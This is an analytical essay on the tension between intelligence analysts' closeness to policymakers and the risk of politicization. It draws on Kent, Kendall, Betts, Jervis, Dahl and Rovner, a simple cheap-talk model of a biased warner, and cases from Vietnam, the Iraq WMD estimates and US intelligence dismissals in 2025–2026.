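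> We judge a coup attempt in the next 60 days unlikely (about 30 percent). The main causes would be unpaid wages and the postponed election. If the army moves, it will probably close the airport, as it did in the last coup. Militias in the north are also arming, and we expect serious violence there whatever the army does. Our confidence is moderate because we have few sources among junior officers.

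The minister is in fact weighing three options. An analyst who knows this could use the same evidence to answer her directly:

- **Wait.** The chance of a coup attempt stays at about 30 percent, and most of the danger comes after the announcement.
- **Advise citizens to leave.** Flying out 4,000 people at 300 a day takes 14 days, so to get them out before the announcement you must advise them within four days. Officers may conclude that foreign governments expect a coup, which could raise the chance to about 35 percent.
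- **Lend the government the back pay.** If the money reaches the soldiers, the chance falls to about 10 percent. If officials steal it, the chance stays at 30. We put the odds of it reaching them at even, which gives about 20 percent overall.

The options paper is better on timing. A minister who reads "unlikely" and "60 days" in the estimate may think she can wait, when she has four days to decide on an evacuation. Its analysts could have worked out the deadline, but they had no reason to count airline seats. The options paper also fits her choices better. She learns that the loan depends on who handles the money, so she can ask whether her government could pay the soldiers directly. This is Kendall's contingent prediction, which gives a cause of the crisis and a way to act on it. The analyst still leaves her to decide how much the loan and the evacuation are worth.

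But the northern militias have disappeared from the paper because none of her options concerns them. The analyst has also had to make more judgments on thinner evidence. The 30 percent rests on what the army is doing now and has done before, while the figures for the loan concern something that has not happened. If the analyst knows that the minister has already half-promised the loan, he might put the odds of the money reaching the soldiers at three in four, which lowers the overall chance of a coup attempt from 20 percent to 15. Nobody could show that he was wrong, and he might not notice that her promise had influenced him. Later events will not show whether he was right either, since she will choose one course and never learn what the others would have done.

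Other ministers may trust the paper less, because a finance minister who opposes the loan, for example, will see an analysis written around his colleague's plans. Analysts could write the general estimate first and circulate it to everyone, then answer the foreign minister's questions separately. That would keep attention on the militias and stop anyone from quietly changing the 30 percent, but it would not protect the estimates about the loan.

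### The safeguards on offer

Advocates of closeness accept that it carries a risk of politicization. To guard against this, Davis relies mainly on training in weighing evidence and considering alternatives. He considers any question from an official legitimate so long as the answer meets professional standards. He would also let analysts help draft policy, for periods as short as a day or a week, provided that nobody presented this work as an intelligence assessment. The congressional commission relied on review by several experts, some of whom would not know what a particular official wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations task force asked intelligence leaders to defend their analysts' independence and wanted competing assessments on controversial subjects.

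Outside review looks the most useful of these for the minister's paper. A colleague who did not know about the minister's half-promise could ask why the analyst thought three-quarters of the money would arrive. But the minister has four days, and review takes time. Blackwill disliked papers that had gone through too many levels of review, because he wanted the analyst's "unvarnished" answer. The more carefully colleagues check the paper, the more it loses the speed and directness that made working closely with the minister worthwhile.

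Rotation could mean two things. The task force wanted analysts to serve in a policy office before promotion to senior posts. This would teach them how officials work, but it would not protect their judgment, and it might give policy officials a say in their careers. Moving analysts to new clients every few years would limit their attachment to any one official, but it would also disrupt the trust that Kerbel and Olcott consider essential.

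Davis, Miller, and Kerbel and Olcott report no tests of these safeguards. The congressional commission called the danger to objectivity "real, but manageable" and cited analysts' training and ethos, as well as review. To test this, researchers could give two groups of analysts the same file on the unpaid army, tell only one group that the minister favours the loan, and compare the odds they give. They could then have outside reviewers check both sets of papers and see whether review narrows any gap.

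## The case that the listener matters more than the distance

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) blames the major intelligence failures mostly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He argues that no reorganisation can prevent this. By contrast, Kent and Kendall disagreed about how close analysts should be to policymakers, but both expected a better arrangement to lead to better decisions.

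### Why reforms do not end failure

Betts argues that evidence is usually too ambiguous to make analysts certain, and that reforms meant to prevent the next failure tend to decay. Officials also begin deciding before the analysis is finished. Analysis and decisions then affect each other, so Betts thinks nobody can separate an intelligence failure from a policy failure.

Betts finds fault with all the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate, merging agencies or changing the rewards for analysts. Some demand more time than leaders have. Even in a junior post on the NSC staff, Betts never had time to read all the analysis relevant to his work. Others solve one problem but create another. For example, a president could have rival advisers argue in front of him, but they would need to be about equally influential and skilled, which is hard to arrange. Even then, the debate would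 strengthen wrong arguments as well as right ones, and the president would have to choose between experts without being one.

Different failures can also call for opposite remedies. A Senate committee traced part of the intelligence failure over Cyprus in 1974 to leaders who preferred the latest raw reports to finished analysis. Before the October War of 1973, officials disregarded signs of an attack because finished analysis had played down the danger. A rule that leaders should trust finished analysis would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

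Few people would dispute that failures will continue, but some arrangements may produce fewer of them than others. A collection of famous failures cannot show whether they do, because it leaves out the warnings that worked. Successful warnings are hard to count, partly because an attacker who learns that he has lost surprise may call off the attack.

### What leaders want from an assessment

In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) explains why leaders and analysts would clash under any arrangement. Leaders have to win support for a policy and then live with having chosen it. Both are easier if the policy looks better than the alternatives in every respect. During the Cold War, supporters of a nuclear test ban argued that atmospheric tests endangered public health and that a ban would improve American security and be easy to verify. Opponents who worried about security came to believe that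 the tests were harmless. Jervis points out that there was no reason to expect all these considerations to favor the same policy. Analysts don't have to win support for a policy, so they are more likely to report that a ban would save lives and also carry military risks, which neither camp wants to hear.

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, told a scholar of the presidency: "You think Presidents should be warned. You're wrong. Presidents should be given confidence." Jervis thinks a leader with only as much confidence as the evidence justified would do little, or would wear himself out with worry. In 1940 Churchill persuaded his cabinet to fight on by claiming that bombing and guerrilla warfare could break an overstretched German economy. Jervis calls the claim a complete fantasy but thinks the decision was right. Leaders who dismiss their analysts are therefore sometimes correct, and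 histories of ignored warnings tend to leave those cases out.

Jervis's examples involve warners at very different distances from decision-makers. When the research arm of the US Forest Service found that the best way to manage forests was to permit some fires, the service, whose founding mission was to prevent fires, abolished the unit. In the 1930s, a Japanese military intelligence unit showed that the campaign in China was draining the economy, and the army reorganised and sidelined the unit. During the 1991 Gulf War, the CIA estimated that bombing had done much less damage than the air force reported. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, demanded that the agency stop making such estimates because they lowered his troops' confidence.

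All these listeners reacted in much the same way, which supports Jervis. But the Forest Service could abolish its own researchers, while Schwarzkopf had no authority to abolish any part of the CIA. The leader's needs explain why he wants to silence a warner, but Jervis's evidence does not refute Kent's point that the warner's distance affects whether he can.

### When a warning can still change a decision

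Jervis argues that an assessment has to arrive after leaders begin to care about a problem and before they make up their minds. For most of 1978, President Carter and his senior aides were occupied with other matters, above all peace between Egypt and Israel. A CIA officer told Jervis that the agency "could not give away intelligence on Iran before the crisis". Once the crisis began, top officials quickly formed their own views, and it was too late for assessments to influence them.

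Once leaders have committed to a plan, they may not act on a warning even when the new evidence is good. In 1944 Eisenhower approved a bold attack deep into German-held territory at Arnhem, partly to keep the peace with his British ally Montgomery. Shortly before the attack, code-breakers discovered that the Germans had more and better troops in the area than the Allies had expected. Jervis believes that the Allies would never have approved the operation if they had known this earlier. By then, reversing the decision would have been politically and psychologically difficult, so they went ahead, and the soldiers who parachuted in to take the last bridge suffered heavy losses.

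Warners may also stop trying. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, did not forward his analysts' pessimistic assessments of a planned American invasion of Cambodia to President Nixon. He realised that Nixon and Henry Kissinger had already decided and that the reports would only infuriate them. The assessments turned out to be accurate. Running a separate agency did not protect Helms enough to make delivering them seem worthwhile.

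This argument about timing partly supports Kendall, since a remote analyst is more likely to miss the right moment. But in the summer of 1978, even an analyst who knew Carter's schedule perfectly would mostly have learned that it left no time for Iran.

Leaders also judge a warning by beliefs they held long before it arrived. Jervis explains McCone's suspicion about Soviet missiles in Cuba this way. McCone had no better evidence than his analysts and was no more careful, but he believed the nuclear balance shaped world politics and so expected Khrushchev to try to improve it. Jervis thinks that on such questions leaders may reasonably prefer advisers who share their general outlook, because an analyst's own outlook will inevitably affect how he reads the evidence.

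That fits Meyer, De Franco and Otto's finding that earlier contact and a similar outlook helped warners get through. But the finding also makes it hard to separate the effect of the listener from the effect of distance. Earlier contact is a form of closeness, and it may have made the listener receptive. People with similar views also tend to seek each other out, so the contact may instead have been a sign of agreement. If so, contact would do little for a warner whose views the minister dislikes. Leaders who listen mainly to like-minded advisers will also miss anything those advisers overlook.

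### Officials who do their own analysis

Stephen Marrin, a scholar of intelligence, thinks analysis often has little influence because officials already assess situations for themselves when making policy. If the analysts agree with them, the analysis is redundant, and if the analysts disagree, the officials keep their own interpretation. Moving the analysts closer to the officials would not change this, since the officials would still prefer their own assessments.

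People inside the profession concede much of the point. Mohr (2023), in *Toward a More Constructive Conversation between Policymakers and Intelligence Analysts*, writes after 19 years in the field that intelligence may be "optional equipment" for senior officials. Another article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, describes how an analyst's assessment looks to a minister compared with the minister's own. The minister has often known foreign leaders for years and has risen by showing good judgment, while the analyst may be an anonymous person in their twenties who bears no responsibility for what happens next.

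Blackwill's reliance on CIA analysts for European domestic politics suggests that the argument has a limit, since analysis seems to matter more when the official has not already studied the subject. Jervis similarly suspects that analysis has the most influence on questions that are important but not yet pressing.

Marrin's claim that agreement is redundant is also too strong. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's leading Soviet expert told him that Khrushchev would remove the missiles even if the United States did not promise to withdraw its own from Turkey, and Jervis says that this gave Kennedy confidence. An assessment can make a leader more confident in a decision without changing it. Such influence leaves little evidence, so a historian who counts only changes of policy will miss it.

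### Surprise attacks that failed

Most of the evidence so far comes from cases that went wrong. Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compares failures with successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compares the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 with the Battle of Midway six months later, when the Americans anticipated the Japanese plan, and then tests his explanation on several classic surprise attacks. For terrorism, he compares the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a plot against New York that the authorities stopped in 1993. An appendix lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012.

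Dahl concludes that preventing an attack takes precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. He gives less weight to the standard explanations, that analysts lack imagination or fail to connect the evidence they have. If he is right, general warnings will rarely stop an attack, however close the analysts are. A policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center compares successful and foiled plots and argues that much of the recent reform of American intelligence was aimed at the wrong problems.

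His two conditions are hard to tell apart. According to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he finds that analysts had the information and presented it before both Pearl Harbor and Midway, and that the main difference was whether commanders were receptive. According to *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, a review by a CIA historian (Burkett, 2017), he blames Pearl Harbor on too little specific intelligence. The readings may be compatible, because a vague warning is easier to reject. But then a commander's refusal to listen could be a result of weak evidence and not a separate cause.

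Burkett also objects that when leaders reject a warning, Dahl blames the agencies for not making it clear or specific enough. By that reasoning, almost any rejected warning would confirm the theory. Dahl replies that a surprise does as much harm whether or not the analysts were right. That is a good reason to study the whole path from evidence to action, but it doesn't help decide who was at fault.

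Strategic Studies Quarterly adds that the listeners in the two halves of the book had different jobs. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while the police and prosecutors who handled terrorism wanted evidence that would stand up in court. Dahl found that persuading leaders was the main difficulty in conventional attacks and that missing evidence mattered more in terrorist ones. Some of that difference may come from how much evidence each profession demands. The list of foiled plots is also skewed toward careless plotters, who are easier to catch.

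Dahl's comparison was not designed to test distance, but Midway suggests that closeness may help. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016), an article on how two men influenced the outcomes, emphasises an analyst who convinced Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet commander, to trust his analysis. Such trust probably requires contact. It is easier to build in a fleet at war, where the admiral soon finds out whether his analyst was right, than in a ministry, where a policy's results may take years to appear.

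### Posts that came and went

American reorganisations should offer a more direct test of distance. Until 1973 the Office of National Estimates, which Kent had run, coordinated the agencies' joint estimates. The government then replaced it with National Intelligence Officers, senior officials who each oversee a subject. The old office produced the mistaken Cuban estimate of 1962, and the new officers supervised most of the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons programmes. Jervis thinks analysts got Iraq wrong mainly because their conclusion was so plausible, given Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. The Cuban estimate had also relied on past behaviour.

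The change did not win over every reader either, since the estimates that Blackwill ignored came from the new officers. Still, two famous errors and one uninterested reader are weak evidence about an arrangement that produced estimates for decades. A proper comparison would need the error rates before and after 1973, but the questions also changed over that time.

The agencies later created a National Intelligence Officer for Warning and then abolished the post. While it existed, warning had an advocate whom other work could not easily distract. But readers knew that this official's job was to raise alarms, which could make his alarms less striking. The abolition alone does not prove that leaders had stopped listening, because governments also close offices to save money or move work elsewhere.

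Comparing countries doesn't avoid the difficulty. Analysts and policymakers work much more closely in Britain than in the United States, and Lamanna (2011), a doctoral dissertation, offers an explanation based on incentives rather than culture. It argues that the United States has less secrecy, less centralised politics and larger organisations, which give people more reason to politicize intelligence and so increase the distance. If so, an American agency that copied British closeness would still have the American incentives. A simple comparison might also blame distance for politicization when the politicization had caused the distance.

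### A model of a warner who leans towards alarm

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of advice in which the listener has reason to doubt the adviser. Suppose a danger's seriousness is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the warner knows the number. The minister wants her response to match it exactly, while the warner wants a response that is higher by a fixed amount, b. He might want this because people will blame him for a missed attack and he doesn't pay for precautions. She knows the size of b but cannot check what he says.

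If the minister took his figures at face value, a warner who knew the danger was 0.40 would report 0.40 plus b to get the stronger response he wants. She would learn to subtract b, and he would then add more, so he cannot keep reporting exact figures honestly. He can still be honest with rough grades, because overstating the danger by a whole grade may bring a response so much stronger than he wants that he prefers to tell the truth.

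The minister's best response to a grade is the middle of the range it covers. At the boundary between two grades, the warner must be indifferent between them, so the response he wants there must be halfway between her two responses. Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. With N grades, the lowest range has a positive width only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

For b = 0.05, three grades give 0.6, which is allowed, and four give 1.2, which is not. The ranges are then about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 wide:

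| Warning | True seriousness | Minister's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A warner who knows that the danger is 0.40 wants a response of 0.45. He says "middle", which gets a response of 0.30, because "high" would get 0.73, which is further from what he wants. But he says "high" for a danger of 0.50 and for one of 0.95, so both get the same response. The minister can distinguish small dangers fairly well, but she overreacts to some serious ones and underreacts to the worst. A warner who leans towards calm by the same amount is vague about small dangers, and his alarms are his most informative messages.

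With b = 0.3, even two grades are impossible, since they would give 1.2 and the limit is 1. The cut-off is b = 0.25. The minister learns nothing and responds at 0.5 whatever the warner says, even if he knows the exact truth, because his wishes are too far from hers.

The model does not include a warner's office or chain of command. Moving him matters only if it changes how biased he is, or how biased the minister thinks he is. Kent would say that an analyst who joins the policy staff takes on its wishes. That brings his wishes closer to the minister's, which could make his warnings more informative to her but less trusted by other officials. A separate agency might be neutral, but if ministers believe that it exaggerates to protect itself, its warnings will lose as much precision as if it did. Meyer and his colleagues' finding about similar outlooks looks much like a small b in the model.

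Real warners can get around the problem in ways that the model excludes. They meet the same official many times and can build a record, which Meyer and his colleagues also found to matter. They can sometimes offer evidence that the minister can check herself. A report that names the target and the date can be tested in a way that a warning of "high" cannot, which is one reason Dahl's specific warnings might get through to a sceptical listener. Strategic warning rarely offers such evidence, so it depends more on what the minister believes about the person giving it.

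## Does closeness bend judgments? Evidence from Vietnam, Iraq and Washington since 2025

Kent expected analysts who worked close to officials to start sharing the officials' wishes. If he was right, politicization should be more common where analysts and officials are close. The best-known American and British disputes allow a rough check. Some officials in these disputes got analysts to change a judgment or its wording, while others left the document alone and misdescribed it in public.

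### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In 1967 the United States was trying to win in Vietnam by wearing down the enemy's forces, so estimates of their size were also used to judge whether the strategy was working. That summer CIA analysts estimated that the enemy had perhaps twice as many people as the military had counted. Blood traces the dispute through conferences in Honolulu in February, at CIA headquarters in August and in Saigon in September. The CIA and the military seemed close to agreement early on, until new people took over military intelligence in Saigon.

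The quarrel was partly about whom to count, especially whether part-time village militias belonged in the total. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, calls the data extremely ambiguous and thinks both sides had a plausible case. But the evidence did not decide the outcome. George Carver, who negotiated for the CIA in Saigon, cabled home that the military's officers seemed to be under orders to keep the total below 300,000, and then accepted their terms. According to Rovner, the White House had pressured the agency and later used the intelligence to support its claim of steady progress. CIA analysts had not changed their minds, but the joint estimate used the lower number.

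Curlee treats this as the classic case of direct manipulation and says that the scale of the Tet Offensive, a few months later, exposed the suppressed numbers. The offensive made the official optimism look foolish, but it could not show whether the military had been wrong to leave out the militias. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst who had fought for the higher figure, accused military intelligence in *Harper's* in 1975 of deliberately understating enemy strength, and a trial in 1984 and 1985 produced a huge amount of evidence. The historian Moïse recommends his own book as the best summary of the dispute but acknowledges that he can hardly be considered unbiased.

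On the face of it, the case supports Kent. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1967, had President Johnson's respect and regularly joined high-level policy discussions. John McCone, the director in 1964, was on cold terms with Johnson when CIA analysts sent the White House two estimates that undercut the reasons for fighting in Vietnam. One dismissed the "domino" theory that communism would spread from country to country. Nobody pressed the analysts to change anything, and officials kept citing the theory.

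Helms's access also had benefits. An official CIA history records that in 1967 and 1968 he gave Johnson some remarkably frank reports from his officers, which went well beyond intelligence. Carver, who had given way on the numbers, became especially influential in early 1968, when Tet forced the administration to rethink the war. A more distant director might have avoided the defeat over the numbers, but he probably would not have got those reports read.

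Military analysts had the most to lose. Rovner cites George Allen, an intelligence official who recalled that military analysts in the early 1960s had orders to write "Headway Reports" containing only signs of progress, and that their careers seemed to depend on it.

### Soviet strength, 1969 and 1976

President Ford at first favoured arms control and détente with the Soviet Union, and the agencies' estimates were broadly consistent with that policy. Hardliners asked him to let outsiders challenge the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces, and he refused. Then Ronald Reagan threatened to take the Republican nomination from him. Ford publicly dropped détente in early 1976, and in May he authorised a panel of prominent hawks, known as Team B, to compete with the agencies' own drafters.

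Nobody in the administration tried to force the drafters to change the text. Rovner classes the episode as indirect politicization because Ford, through his choice of critics, signaled which way he expected the analysts to move. The 1976 estimate was more pessimistic than earlier ones, but the Soviet arsenal was also growing, so it is difficult to say how much of the change came from the panel. A rival team is one of the standard safeguards against bias, and the Council on Foreign Relations task force later recommended competing assessments on controversial subjects. But it works poorly as a safeguard when everyone on the team is known to lean the same way and a president in electoral trouble has approved it.

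Seven years earlier, Richard Nixon had pressed the analysts harder, though he was much less close to them. He regarded the CIA as part of the liberal establishment of the north-east, disliked Helms and believed that he and his national security adviser could do their own strategic analysis. Kent's theory predicts that such a president would ignore intelligence, and Nixon mostly did until he needed Congress to pay for a missile defence system. His administration argued that a new Soviet missile, the SS-9, was bringing Moscow close to being able to destroy American missiles in a first strike. CIA analysts doubted both that the missile could do this and that Moscow was committed to trying. Despite the distant relationship, the White House pressed for changes to the estimate and had Helms appear in public beside the secretary of defense, because the analysts' opinion had become useful.

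### The charges against Robert Gates

Resentments from the fights of the 1970s complicate the next case. William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, had been a founding member of the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish lobby group. Several analysts accused him and Gates, then his head of analysis, of pushing them to exaggerate the Soviet threat. Most of the pressure they described came through editing and review inside the agency.

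Witnesses at Gates's confirmation hearings in 1991 described unwelcome estimates that had survived. The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction* lists several:

- Analysts judged the Soviet Union unlikely to start using chemical weapons in a war with NATO, just when Reagan was asking Congress for a new chemical weapons programme.
- They found that Soviet military spending was levelling off.
- In 1981 they reported no proof that Moscow was masterminding terrorism around the world, to Casey's chagrin.
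- One estimate rated Soviet missiles less accurate than earlier estimates had, which "caused a lot of grief".

Harold Ford, a veteran analyst who opposed Gates's nomination, gave the testimony about terrorism, so Gates's defenders were not alone in saying that analysts had sometimes resisted. Analysts may still have bent on other subjects. The Senate heard contradictory evidence and confirmed Gates, but its vote did not settle the historical question. Rovner excludes the episode from his study because he cannot tell whether anyone politicized the estimates or whether analysts were still angry about Team B.

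In *Guarding Against Politicization* (1992), Gates, the new director, told CIA staff that truth, so far as they could determine it, "is what our work is all about". As Tomes summarizes it, Gates warned that politicization could arise through ordinary management, such as a shift of emphasis, a senior official's questions while the agencies were agreeing a text, or the closing of routes by which analysts expressed dissent. He told managers to welcome disagreement and cut layers of review, and told analysts to challenge their managers and resist smoothing everything into a consensus. The CIA had surveyed its analysts, and the resulting report made similar proposals, which Ford thought did not go far enough.

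If Gates was right about where the pressure on analysts arises, moving the agency further from the White House would not change that pressure, because the people who approve an analyst's drafts work in the same building and have a say in his next promotion.

### Iraq: what the American inquiries asked

Before the Iraq war, CIA director George Tenet decided to give the White House clear judgments even though the evidence was ambiguous, and he ended up arguing for its policy in public. Rovner finds that the agencies' estimates of Iraqi weapons grew more alarming in the second half of 2002, although no new information justified the change.

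The inquiries into Iraq asked a narrower question, whether pressure had changed analysts' judgments. The Senate's 2004 report found no analyst who had been pressed into changing a judgment on Iraqi weapons. It left out how the administration had used intelligence in public, because the parties had agreed to postpone that subject. In 2005 a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb also found that pressure had not altered any judgment about Iraqi weapons, though it thought analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubts about the conventional view. The president had not authorised it to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. When the Senate committee published its second report in June 2008, Senator John Rockefeller said the administration had repeatedly presented as fact intelligence that was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent".

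Pillar, who had overseen the agencies' joint assessments on the Middle East, objected that asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them would catch only the crudest politicization. An analyst who had leaned towards the welcome answer without noticing could honestly say no. The objection is sound, but it makes Pillar's own view hard to refute, since no answer from an analyst would count against it. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also thought that Iraq probably had some banned weapons. This suggests that American analysts would have made much of the mistake without pressure, and that pressure, if it mattered, mainly made them more certain.

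Davis's January 2003 paper on the row over Iraq and al-Qaida, *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, gives a better test of politicization than the inquiries used. He defends officials who send analysts back for another look, since even one chance in four can make a threat worth pursuing. But he also counts an assessment as politicized if the analyst disregards sound method so conspicuously that it distorts the result, whatever the motive. By that standard, an analyst who was never pressed could still have produced a politicized estimate. A drawback of this definition is that it gives carelessness and dishonesty the same label.

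Officials also bypassed the estimates. Tomes cites three examples from Betts, all from 2002 and 2003. Policymakers tried to push out the intelligence officer who oversaw Latin America and a biological weapons specialist at the State Department, both of whom had views on Cuba and Syria that did not suit the administration. They released material on Iraqi weapons without the dissents and then forbade the agencies to express any. The Pentagon set up its own team of analysts, whose work went to the White House without the other agencies seeing it first.

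The claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger reached the public after CIA analysts had cast doubt on it. In October 2002 the White House wanted to include it in a major speech. The analysts were sceptical because Iraq already had 550 tonnes of the material, a French consortium ran the mines and one of the mines had flooded. George Tenet, the CIA's director, got the claim taken out. Speechwriters put it back in drafts of the president's State of the Union address the following January. A White House official telephoned the head of the CIA's weapons analysis centre, who agreed that the claim would be technically correct as long as the president did not attribute it to American intelligence. Tenet received the draft and did not check it. The White House knew of the CIA's doubts throughout, and Tenet had the access to stop the claim, as he had in October.

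### Iraq: the British dossier

The heads of Britain's intelligence agencies sat with senior officials from the policy departments on the Joint Intelligence Committee, which wrote the country's joint assessments. Kent would have disliked this arrangement. In March 2002 the committee told ministers that intelligence on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy". In September the government published a dossier on those weapons, in the committee's name, to answer strong opposition from the public and the governing Labour Party. Tony Blair wrote in his foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

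A draft of the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq stated that Saddam was prepared to use chemical and biological weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Tony Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, asked for a rewrite because this helped people who argued that only an attack would create the danger. John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, agreed to remove the condition and told Lord Hutton's inquiry that he had looked at the intelligence again first. Hutton accepted that Scarlett had acted properly, but he could not rule out that Blair's wish for a strong document had subconsciously influenced the committee's wording.

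Lord Butler, who reviewed the intelligence in 2004, looked for signs that the policy departments had systematically distorted the committee's assessments and found none. He did criticise the dossier, which did not make clear the committee's warnings that the intelligence was thin. He also found that publishing it under the committee's authority put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reported in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments with unjustified certainty and that the committee should have corrected Blair's "beyond doubt". It found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text. Powell's request makes that conclusion look generous, although whether a request is improper depends on what the intelligence would support.

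Butler wanted the committee's chair to be someone with experience of dealing with ministers at a very senior level who was "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in his last post. He did not propose moving the committee away from ministers. By the time he reported, the government had chosen Scarlett as the next head of MI6. Butler supported that appointment, but if the chair were in his last post, the question of whether a later job was a reward would not arise.

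Rovner argues that publication also made the judgments harder to change, because British and American agencies had put their names to a public case and could not revise it without admitting that they had been badly wrong. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq and reported no sign of a revived weapons programme, neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered their judgments.

### Rovner's explanation

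Rovner argues that leaders sometimes pressure analysts instead of ignoring them because intelligence is valuable in public debate. Voters and legislators assume that secret agencies have information that others lack, so the agencies' agreement helps a leader sell a policy, and their dissent, if it gets out, helps the opposition.

He concludes that leaders politicize intelligence when they have publicly committed to a policy and face at least one "critical constituency", a domestic group able to wreck the policy or damage their careers. They demand changes directly if both pressures are strong and hint at them if either is weaker. Johnson met neither condition in 1964, but by 1967 he had staked his presidency on a strategy of attrition and faced an antiwar movement and a restless Congress.

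To test this, Rovner compares pairs of cases and asks what rival theories would have predicted:

| Cases | If contact between individuals matters | If place in the organisation matters | If an agency's need for protection matters | What Rovner finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1964 and 1967 | pressure in 1967, when Helms was close | no change | no clear prediction | pressure only in 1967 |
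| Soviet forces, 1969 and 1976 | neglect in 1969, because Nixon kept away | more pressure in 1976, after a reorganisation brought officials closer to the drafters | more pressure in 1976, when Congress was investigating the agencies | pressure in both years, more direct in 1969 |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | no clear prediction | more pressure in Britain | more pressure in the United States, where the agencies faced blame for September 11 | a similar pattern in both |

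The middle row provides most of the evidence against Kent. The agencies were weaker and closer to officials in 1976 than in 1969, yet officials treated them more roughly in 1969.

Some cases fit Rovner's theory less well than they first appear to. Ford had a strong commitment and a strong opponent, which should have produced direct pressure. Analysts got only hints, and Rovner has to explain this by saying that Ford privately meant to return to détente after the election. Rovner also writes that the British government made no firm commitment to military action until shortly before the war, which is hard to reconcile with the dossier published six months earlier. Identifying politicization is also a matter of judgment. Where no document records an order, Rovner looks for corroborated complaints, sudden departures from normal practice, and estimates that conceal uncertainty. But honest, overconfident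 analysts could also produce estimates that conceal uncertainty.

A more serious weakness is that almost all of Rovner's cases are famous scandals. To know how often commitment and opposition lead to pressure, a researcher would also need cases in which a leader had both but left the analysts alone. The Vietnam estimates of 1964 do not fill that gap, because Johnson then had neither. Rovner's pairs are therefore evidence against the claim that closeness causes the pressure, but weaker evidence that his two conditions usually cause it.

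### Washington since 2025

Days after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his homeland security adviser asked the National Intelligence Council whether the Venezuelan government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who relayed the request as a White House official, says its wording almost matched the conditions of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which the administration then used to deport Venezuelans. The council found no such direction. Mike Collins, its acting chair, refused a request to reconsider, and in May the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed him and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025) dates the dismissals to a few weeks after the assessment.

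Gabbard's office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. According to WOKV, it told reporters, without giving examples, that the two dismissed officials had opposed Trump. The council's finding did not change, and a declassified version was public before the dismissals.

In August 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June the agency's analysts had judged in an early assessment that American strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites had set Iran's nuclear programme back by months, according to Just Security, which drew on press accounts of the leaked document. Trump had said that the strikes "obliterated" the programme, and Hegseth cited CIA, Israeli and international reports that the damage would take years to repair. The analysts may have been wrong, since their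 finding was preliminary and their confidence limited, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth fires director of Defense Intelligence Agency*.

The link between the assessment and the dismissal is plausible but unproven. In *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency, Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse*, Strobel, Robertson and Lamothe cite sources who gave no reason beyond "loss of confidence", the phrase Hegseth had used for other officers in a wider purge. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, immediately linked the dismissal to the assessment and complained in a statement that the administration treated intelligence as a loyalty test (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025).

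Administration officials argue that they are undoing earlier politicization. Their best evidence is a CIA review of the 2016 assessment that Russia had interfered in that year's election to help Trump. Curlee, who is otherwise scathing, accepts that the review identified real faults, including a rushed timetable and a decision to include a dossier of unverified allegations over senior analysts' objections. She adds that the Senate's bipartisan inquiry had upheld the assessment. Flaws in the 2016 assessment's methods are a reason to correct it, but they do little to justify dismissing Collins, whose critics have not publicly identified a comparable fault in his assessment.

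Both dismissals fit Rovner's conditions, since Trump had made public claims and faced opponents in the courts and in Congress who could use the analysts' findings against him. Other measures do not fit, such as his first-day decision to revoke the security clearances of 51 former intelligence officers, who no longer had estimates to change. Curlee calls such measures retaliation, a separate form of politicization aimed at the workforce instead of any single conclusion.

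Retaliation would do its damage later, by discouraging analysts from writing warnings, and the evidence for that is thin so far. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a Reuters report from just before the November 2026 midterm elections, cites three officials who said that some analysts avoid contradicting the White House, but they did not say on which subjects. The report also describes something closer to irrelevance than to self-censorship. The CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, during a feud with Gabbard's office, and five current and former officials said that the council had written none focused on the war with Iran. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the council's work, and an official in the director's office said output was close to historic levels. A fuller version, Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing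 Has Fractured Under Trump*, adds an official's remark that the CIA has recently begun co-authoring some assessments again.

The White House has also bypassed analysts when publishing intelligence. In the July 2026 release on Chinese election interference, Curlee singles out a three-page CIA note asserting that the Chinese Communist Party decided in 2018 to defeat Trump. It had no date, serial number, named office or description of its sources, which the agencies normally supply so that readers can judge how far to trust a claim. A more equivocal note on Venezuela in the same release, written by CIA analysts, included all of these details.

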